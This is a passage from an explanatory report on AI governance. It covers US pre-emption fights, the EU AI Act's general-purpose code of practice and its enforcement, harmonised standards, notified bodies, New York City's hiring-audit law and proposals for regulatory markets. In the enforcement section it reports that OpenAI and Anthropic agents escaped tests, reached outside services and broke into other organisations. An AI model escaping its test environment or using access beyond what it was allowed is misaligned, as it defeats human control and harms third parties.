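Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws. Supporters then tried to add a pre-emption provision to the annual defence bill, and 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. Congress left the provision out of the bill.

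The Trump administration also tried to limit state AI laws through a December 2025 executive order, which IAPP describes as relying on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, opened an inquiry into whether it could pre-empt state AI laws. An executive order puts pressure on states, but only an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling can override their statutes.

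In mid-November 2026, a comprehensive AI bill was before Congress but had not passed, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Congress had therefore not yet replaced the state laws with a federal one.

A developer can probably write one safety framework for both California and New York, because New York rewrote its act to resemble California's. The burden of complying with multiple state laws is therefore still modest for safety frameworks, though opponents of state laws fear that companies will have to follow fifty sets of rules. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a comparable federal reporting rule in place of its own. A federal law with equal duties and an expert agency would be better than two state laws with small fines. If Congress overrode the state laws without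 replacing them, American developers could again ignore their own frameworks, unless the FTC or a court found that they had misled the public.

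## The European codes of practice

California's SB 53 lets each large developer decide how much to commit to in its safety plan. In the European Union, independent experts wrote a shared code of practice that lists what a plan must contain. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but they must follow the underlying law either way, and the European Commission enforces that law. The code covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products.

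### From the legal duty to a signed code

The duties come from two articles of the AI Act. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model for the authorities and for companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of free open-source models are largely exempt from the documentation duties.

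Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could do harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would pass the EU threshold in under twelve days. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model against theft and attack.

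Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how many hours or weeks count as undue delay. Article 56 therefore makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for getting codes of practice written. The office may invite model providers and national authorities to take part, and academics, campaign groups and other companies may contribute.

Drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice began in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text, and about 1,000 participants could comment on it. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts gathered comments partly through a public survey and workshops for model providers. Critics later objected to the workshops.

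The code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then assessed the code and declared that it adequately covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

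### The chapters on transparency and copyright

The code has three chapters. Two of them correspond to Article 53 and are open to every provider.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) contains three measures built around a standard form. A signatory records facts such as the model's size, the origin of its training data and the energy used in training. It keeps the form accurate and up to date, and gives the relevant parts to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the AI Office. A firm that sells a hiring tool based on someone else's model needs this information to meet its own duties. The public does not see the form unless the signatory chooses to publish it.

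Under the copyright chapter, a signatory's web crawlers must respect machine-readable notices in which authors and publishers refuse the use of their work. The crawlers must not bypass paywalls and must avoid sites known for piracy. The signatory must also take steps to stop its model from reproducing protected works, and must name a contact for complaints. Courts still decide whether a company that follows these measures has infringed copyright.

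### Inside the Safety and Security chapter

The third chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), is for the few developers that Article 55 covers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter's ten commitments are easiest to follow through the example of an invented company that is about to train its first model above the threshold.

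The company notifies the Commission and must adopt a safety framework within four weeks. The framework defines tiers of risk, the safeguards for each tier, and the point at which the company would consider a risk unacceptable. It must also include an estimate of when the company's models will reach the next tier, so that safeguards are ready in time. The company sends the full text to the AI Office within five business days and reviews the framework at least once a year.

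Every signatory must then assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights. For each risk, the company works out how the harm could happen, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Tests can miss some of a model's abilities, so the company must leave a safety margin when it compares the results with its risk tiers. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

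Before release, the company writes a model report that gives the test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The AI Office should have this report by the day of release, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and complete it within 15 business days. The company does not have to wait for an answer before releasing the model. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

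Independent evaluators have to test the model too. A company can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could apply often, because few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and some of those have commercial ties to the developers. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises an AI Office workshop on how qualified and independent such evaluators need to be.

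The code sets a deadline for the first report after something goes wrong, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

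This list is wider than California's, because a serious break-in by an AI agent may have to be reported under the code even if nobody is hurt.

Commitment 8 concerns who inside the company answers for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities. Risk owners manage the risks that their part of the business creates. People responsible for support and monitoring help the risk owners and check their work. Those responsible for assurance, such as internal or outside auditors, test whether the arrangement works, and a board committee or similar body oversees it all. The company must give each of them enough staff, money, information and computing power. The four layers of the White House accord of September 2026 look very similar. The European version has stronger backing because the company must describe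 the arrangement in a framework that a regulator reads.

Outsiders see much less, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, a watchdog could spot OpenAI's missing risk tiers because the documents were public. Under the European code, it is mainly up to the AI Office to notice such gaps.

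### What a signature gives a company

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the code as an "adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance. Signatories that follow it will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance another way. Under the Act, the Commission can also consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine.

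The law presumes that a company following a harmonised standard, a technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, meets the requirements the standard covers. As the European Parliament's research service points out, only such a standard brings this presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. A signatory of the code can only offer its conduct as evidence that it complies. The Commission has agreed that the code covers the right subjects, but it may still find that a particular company's tests or safeguards fall short of Article 55.

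Breaking the code is not in itself an offence either. The Commission would have to show a breach of the Act. California's law is stricter in this respect, because a large developer that does not follow its own framework violates the statute.

The European Commission's current list has 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Another version of the same page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 28. The names only on the longer list belong to little-known organisations. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are on neither list.

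Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, saying that other parts of the code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright rules were overreach.

A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the provider compare its measures with those in the code and explain any differences. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, since the AI Office will know less about how they work. This applies to xAI for transparency and copyright, and to Meta for the whole code. The code therefore has some influence even on companies that reject it.

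### The powers behind the code

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026) sets out the Commission's powers by article in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through experts, and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
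| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

The Commission's powers escalate much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. The Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the provider before it issues an order. The provider can offer commitments during this dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. It can also fine a company that gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model, even if no one has proved that the model is unsafe.

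The fines are far larger than California's, with a maximum of 900 million euros for a developer with a turnover of 30 billion. In the earlier example of a 20 million euro test, a fine of 900 million would lead the company to run the test if the chance of discovery exceeded 1.6 percent. With a fine of 1 million, that chance would have to exceed 29 percent. The calculation assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum, which it may well not do for a first offence.

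Even a 1.6 percent chance requires someone to look. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office has also opened complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on a model, and a separate channel for whistleblowers. These channels may matter more than the office's own tests for anything that happens inside a laboratory.

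### The first cases and the argument about testing

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, considers their title, "Simple request for information", misleading. Mätzler writes that the office expected providers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

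Developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many of these companies had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

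Companies did not always cooperate fully. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a library of shared software. In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins at other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews article, reports that the office had found the documents the two companies provided voluntarily to be insufficient.

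Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission plans formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service, and the break-ins happened during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes, from Euronews, Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent has been put into service. It also quotes an unnamed Commission official, who agreed that the Commission would not police testing as such but said that the Act becomes enforceable once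 a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading of that phrase is probably the better one. Under the Act, putting a system into service means supplying it for use, and nobody supplied these agents to Hugging Face. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape does not seem to fit that definition.

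Another of the Commission's arguments relies less on the escape. It told Soares that a provider's duty to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this view, a poorly secured test could be evidence that the provider managed those risks badly. The argument is strongest for a model that the provider already sells in Europe or releases later, and weakest for an experimental model that it never releases.

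Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the code, kept their promises under it. The code's safety chapter covers a model's development as well as its release. Investigators could compare what happened with the companies' specific commitments. The exemption would still apply, however, because the code is a way of complying with the Act and cannot widen the Act's scope.

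### Codes on marked images and on disinformation

A second code under the AI Act, from 2026, covers synthetic content. Companies can use it to show that they meet their Article 50 duties to mark such content and disclose deepfakes. More than 180 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that OpenAI has signed and uses both attached records of a file's origin and a hidden watermark.

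The longer list of signatories does not show that this code works better. Article 50 applies to many more organisations than the rules for general-purpose models, and marking a picture costs much less than testing whether a model can help build weapons. Compliance is also easier to observe, because anyone with the right software can generate an image and look for the mark, whereas outsiders cannot easily check how a company secured a test. Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marks, so there has been little time to see how many did.

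Enforcement could be the weaker part. National authorities share responsibility for Article 50 with the AI Office, but Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

The EU's code on disinformation is older. Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the companies that signed the first version in 2018, when no law required such commitments. They promised to act against fake accounts and to make political advertising more transparent. The Commission found in 2020 that they applied the code unevenly and that it lacked good measures of success. A stronger version followed in 2022. Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk and soon to be renamed X, left in May 2023 without penalty.

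By then the EU had passed the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, with fines of up to 6 percent of turnover. In July 2025 the disinformation code became a code of conduct under that act. Signatories can use it to show that they are reducing the risk, and outside auditors must check every year whether they keep their commitments. X remains outside the code but is still subject to the act, and in December 2025 the Commission fined it 120 million euros for breaches that included the misleading use of blue ticks for "verified" accounts.

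The legal backing also made commitments less attractive to companies, which could choose which ones to accept and knew that auditors would check them. In January 2025, before the change took effect, Google told the Commission that it would not take on the code's fact-checking commitments. The code for general-purpose models limits companies' choice of commitments, because a company signs whole chapters and must prove compliance some other way for any chapter it rejects.

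### Did industry water down the AI code?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, accused the Commission in April 2025 of giving large technology companies privileged access to the drafting of the code. Model providers had their own workshops with the experts who wrote it, while campaign groups had far fewer chances to speak to those experts directly.

Critics could also point to the third draft, which moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of risks that companies need only consider. The experts who wrote that draft said they had refined the measures "while maintaining the Code's Objectives". The Commission says independent experts wrote the finished code in a process open to many interests. It also found the code adequate, which amounts to rejecting the charge.

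The critics have a good case on access. Consulting the developers separately made practical sense, since they know how testing works and would have to carry out the measures, but it also let them argue that a measure was too expensive with nobody present to dispute it. Developers that signed the code still have influence after its publication, because signatories belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply it.

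The evidence on content is more mixed. The final text kept several requirements that companies had reason to resist, including outside evaluation, short deadlines for incident reports and full access to their frameworks for the regulator. Fundamental rights returned as a category in which every signatory must look for systemic risks, though discrimination is still not one of the four risks that all must assess. Meta's complaint that the code goes too far is weak evidence that industry did not get everything it wanted, because a company has an interest in complaining about any rule that costs it money.

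*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most measures, the study found relevant passages from at least five companies. It did not check whether the companies did what they had written, but the result makes it hard to argue that the code imposes impossible burdens. The result also suggests that the experts who drafted the code mostly collected existing good practice instead of demanding something new.

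Writing down existing practice is still useful where companies might otherwise abandon it. A signatory that loosens its framework has to send the AI Office the new version and explain the change. But the code's most important concession is that each company still sets its own limit for acceptable risk, as under the Seoul commitments. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that so much discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents in particular. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk that the company considers acceptable, but it would need its own evidence about the model to defend the order in court.

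## Technical standards, self-certification and outside auditors

Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, get a presumption of conformity if they follow a harmonised standard. The code of practice for general-purpose models does not bring this presumption. Most providers of high-risk systems also check their own systems before sale. The EU has regulated many ordinary products this way since the mid-1980s, and toys and lifts go through much the same process.

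### From a broad requirement to a CE mark

Suppose a firm wants to sell employers a tool that ranks job applicants. Article 10 of the Act requires the tool's training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". Neither article sets a numerical threshold, so the firm cannot tell how many applicants over 60 its data should include, or how often the tool may misjudge a good candidate.

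A harmonised standard is supposed to settle such questions. The Commission requests one from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. A joint committee of experts, many of whom work for companies, drafts the text and seeks consensus, and the national bodies vote on the result. The standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has found that it meets the request and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

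A firm that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the EU AI Act, so an authority that suspects a breach has to prove that the tool falls short. The firm may ignore the standard, but then it has to show that its own method satisfies the Act. If the standards bodies do not deliver a suitable standard, the European Commission can write "common specifications" itself, and these carry the same presumption.

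The firm then carries out the conformity assessment alone, under Annex VI of the Act, so no outsider has to examine the tool before an employer starts using it. The firm verifies that its quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for designing, testing and correcting products, meets the Act's requirements, and checks its technical documentation to see whether the tool does too. It also confirms that its development of the tool and its plan for monitoring it after sale match the documentation. Finally, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database.

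Under Annex VII, an inspection organisation authorised by a member state, called a notified body, examines the provider's quality management system and documentation. It has access to the training and test data, and it can run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests unconvincing. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate for a limited period and audits the provider regularly. The provider needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect compliance.

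| Type of high-risk system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Systems in seven of the eight Annex III areas, including hiring, credit and education | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body, or a public authority if the police, immigration or asylum services will use the system |
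| Products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body |

Some of the results are odd. Software that infers the mood of customer hotline callers from their voices counts as biometric, so a notified body may have to examine it, but software that selects job applicants for interviews does not need that examination, even though a mistake can keep someone from getting a job. Legislators initially limited outside assessment because they reasoned that existing inspection organisations knew about product safety but had little experience with risks such as discrimination. The Commission can extend it to the other seven areas without new legislation.

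Standards also affect who checks whether a system complies. Without them, the provider of a biometric system has to go to a notified body. Some product safety laws let a manufacturer check its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a manufacturer whose product is a high-risk AI system keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. A missing standard can therefore leave a company needing an outside inspection as well as unsure what the law requires.

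### The standards that came late

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. CEN and CENELEC missed both that deadline and the Commission's extension to August 2025. The standards had to cover subjects such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight, which are hard to standardise for systems with uses as different as credit scoring and exam marking.

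The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. As that date approached, providers had no standards to follow, and many member states had not yet set up the authorities and inspection arrangements that the Act requires. The Digital Omnibus gives both delays as reasons for postponing the rules. The European Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Omnibus is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline.

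The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, even if the standards are still missing.

The postponement will last longer for some systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply stays outside them until its design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that the provider can keep selling copies of the same model on these terms. A firm that launches a ranking tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without a conformity assessment, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Software firms usually want to update their products, which may limit how much they use the exemption, but the exemption still gives them a reason to launch early and delay improvements. But providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply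 by August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". People who think the Act demands too little have a different reason to dislike the delay, because job applicants and borrowers wait another 16 months for the Act's protection.

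Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of the first standard, EN 18286, to 12 July 2026. The presumption of conformity became available on 14 October, after the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal. EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard under the Act that month.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as giving requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. The standard is useful to providers because the Act requires them to have such a system. For the firm with the ranking tool, it covers how to organise work on bias but sets no limit on the bias itself. The American chemical industry's auditors also checked management systems, and researchers found no detectable effect on emissions. The European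 scheme should do better once there are standards for the AI systems themselves, because providers will then have to compare their products with something specific.

### Private committees and questions of rights

The main objection to this method is that it lets private committees settle questions of rights. A standard on bias, for example, has to define bias. It could require a ranking tool to select men and women at similar rates, or to predict job performance equally well for both. A tool can pass one test and fail the other, and the choice between them affects who gets work. Voters can remove a parliament that chooses badly, but not a technical committee.

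Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, see a "democratic deficit" in the use of standards organisations to regulate AI. They observe that governments turn to these organisations because statutes and court rulings are poorly suited to controlling AI in technical detail. But many of the decisions are about values, such as how much risk to people's welfare a society should accept in return for greater efficiency. Large companies can also afford to send staff to years of committee meetings, while a group that represents rejected job applicants usually cannot.

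Secrecy about how the EU's AI standards are developed strengthens the objection. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Defenders of the system can reply that elected legislators wrote the requirements and that a standard cannot lower them. The Commission can refuse to cite a weak standard, and Parliament or a member state can object to it. Consumer representatives also take part alongside companies. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the start. The Court of Justice of the European Union has also brought standards closer to ordinary law. It ruled in 2016 that harmonised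 standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that the Commission had been wrong to refuse public access to four of them.

This reply works well for questions like how to record a test or describe a data set, where engineers know more than politicians and little depends on political values. It is much less convincing on how large a difference between groups the law should tolerate. An official who wants to reject a standard on that point has to argue with the committee's experts while companies are waiting for the text. Parliament could reduce the problem by deciding the few most contested limits itself and leaving measurement methods to the committee.

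### Who pays the auditor

Annex VII requires assessment by an outside auditor, called a notified body, but the provider chooses this body and pays its fees. A strict notified body may therefore lose customers to a lenient one. Member states supervise notified bodies and can withdraw their authorisation, which limits leniency somewhat.

The breast implant scandal at Poly Implant Prothèse shows that an outside certificate can offer little assurance about a product. In 2010 French inspectors found that the company had filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality management system for years but had not tested the implants. Its inspectors always came by appointment, and the company deceived them. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that EU law at the time placed no general duty on notified bodies to examine devices or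 make unannounced visits.

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain factories there had needed a yearly pollution audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on an experiment, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left one group, of 240 plants, under the old system.

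The other 233 plants could no longer choose their auditor. The researchers assigned one at random and paid a fixed fee from a common pool, so an auditor had nothing to gain by pleasing the plant. Engineers then repeated some of the auditors' measurements at the same chimneys without warning the auditors. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new terms were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Most of that reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which probably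 had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the random assignment, the common pool or the repeat checks. It also concerned something that a second engineer can measure with the same instrument. Two competent auditors of a hiring tool may use different data and definitions of bias, so their results can differ without either one cheating. Still, most proposals for AI audits resemble Gujarat's old system more than its new one. The White House accord of September 2026, for example, does not prevent a company from choosing and paying its own auditor.

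### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, an employer in the city may use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

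The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group, and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most successful group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7. American discrimination law has a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves further investigation. The New York law sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

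A few months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell University students, acting as job applicants, checked whether 391 employers had published the audits. Most of the employers were firms that had hired Cornell graduates. Each student spent up to half an hour per employer searching its website and its profiles on job sites. *Null Compliance* (2024), the study based on their work, reports that only 18 employers had published an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

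The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some used no such tool, and others may have sent their notices by email, which the law allows. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether a company is breaking the law or the law does not apply to it. When the consumer organisation Consumer Reports wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 answered, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, so the law had changed its behaviour without producing an audit.

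Employers could easily say that the law did not cover them because of how New York City defines an automated tool. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can use the same program, and only the one whose recruiters rely on it more needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use. A European provider can similarly exempt its own system, but it has to register the exemption in a public database. New York has no register of tools or audits.

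Publishing an audit can also expose the employer to lawsuits, because a rejected applicant or the federal agency that enforces discrimination law could use a low impact ratio as evidence. Fines for a single violation that lasts all year total at most $547,500. Leaving aside any damage to its reputation, a company whose lawyers expect publication to cost more than that saves money by not publishing, even if the city is certain to catch it.

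The published results fit this explanation. Of 386 impact ratios in the audits the students found, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the 0.8 test. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. This does not prove that employers hid bad results on a large scale, but the public cannot treat the published audits as a fair sample.

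The city did little to find missing audits. The study notes that enforcement depended on complaints and that the law gave the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, no power to investigate on its own initiative. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the agency's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's press release, which the blog 100percentbronx (2025) republished, adds that the agency struggled to spot breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

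The blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* gives the comptroller's figures. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The city agency had received two complaints in two years. When the auditors tested the city's hotline with 12 calls, staff directed only three correctly.

Two complaints do not show that applicants were content, because applicants who do not know that software rejected them have no reason to complain, and the employers with the most to hide are the least likely to tell them. The gap between one problem and 17 reflects worse on the city, because it suggests that a more careful review would have found many more problems even under this law. Lawyers at DLA Piper expect stricter enforcement as a result of the audit.

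In Gujarat, the regulator knew which factories needed an audit, and the law limited their emissions. New York had no list of the employers that needed an audit and set no limit for their hiring tools to meet. Its law also made employers responsible for getting the audit, but they mostly rent their software from vendors, so neither the employer nor the auditor usually has access to the program's inner workings or its training data. The European rules put the main duties on the provider, which has that access, but for hiring tools they omit the most ambitious part of New York's law, the independent auditor.

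### Private regulators that compete for customers

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want to give private inspectors a much larger role. They first published the idea of "regulatory markets" in 2019. The government would decide what regulation has to achieve, and license private companies to achieve it. Businesses that use or develop AI would have to hire one of these private regulators, but could choose which one.

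A city might require that employers' hiring tools do not put any group at an unjustified disadvantage. A company that wanted a licence to regulate those employers would have to convince the city that its methods achieve this. It might write rules for its clients and inspect them, or connect its own software to their recruitment systems and test a sample of decisions every night. The city would check the results among each regulator's clients, without needing to approve each method, and would revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients went on discriminating.

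Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation requires the state to read a separate rulebook for every company. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the state would supervise perhaps a dozen private regulators, which would supervise the companies. The proposed standards body for frontier AI would also put a private organisation between state and industry, but one without competitors. Hadfield and Clark consider competition essential and expect it to drive investment in new technology for supervising AI, which they doubt the public sector would develop itself. A private regulator could also work in many countries, with a licence from each, so governments would not have to agree on common rules first.

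The danger is that companies will choose the least demanding regulator. Credit rating agencies competed for fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top ratings to many bonds that later collapsed. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark would have the state audit the regulators and withdraw licences. The Gujarat experiment provides some support for this, because auditors became far more honest once somebody repeated their measurements. But the experiment also stopped factories from choosing their auditors, and a government that did the same with regulators would remove the competition on which regulatory markets depend. It could let companies choose and rely on repeat checks alone, though nobody knows whether those would have been enough in Gujarat.

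A regulator's results are also easier to judge for some risks than for others. Hadfield and Clark mention the rate at which a bank approves fraudulent transactions, which a government can compare between regulators every few months. It could not do this for the risk that an AI model helps someone build a biological weapon, because years without an attack might reflect either good regulation or luck, and the government would find out which only after an attack. There are also so few frontier developers that a private regulator might have only two clients, and it would be reluctant to fail either.

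The proposal also removes only part of the democratic deficit. Elected politicians make the important choice when the government's target is a number, but when the target is a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices with an "unjustifiable disparate impact", the private regulator has to decide in practice what is justifiable, much as a standards committee does.

Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every case. These markets seem most promising where harm is frequent and measurable and there are many companies to supervise, as in hiring, lending or fraud detection. New York could have used a private regulator of this kind if its law had also specified the required result.

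California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary system in which private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", approved by the attorney general, would certify AI models and applications. A developer could use its certificate as a defence if sued over harm the AI had caused. This would give companies a reason to take part. It would also make careless certification more harmful, because the victims of a dangerous product could find it harder to win damages than if nobody had inspected it.

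## State approval, inspection and the power to stop a system

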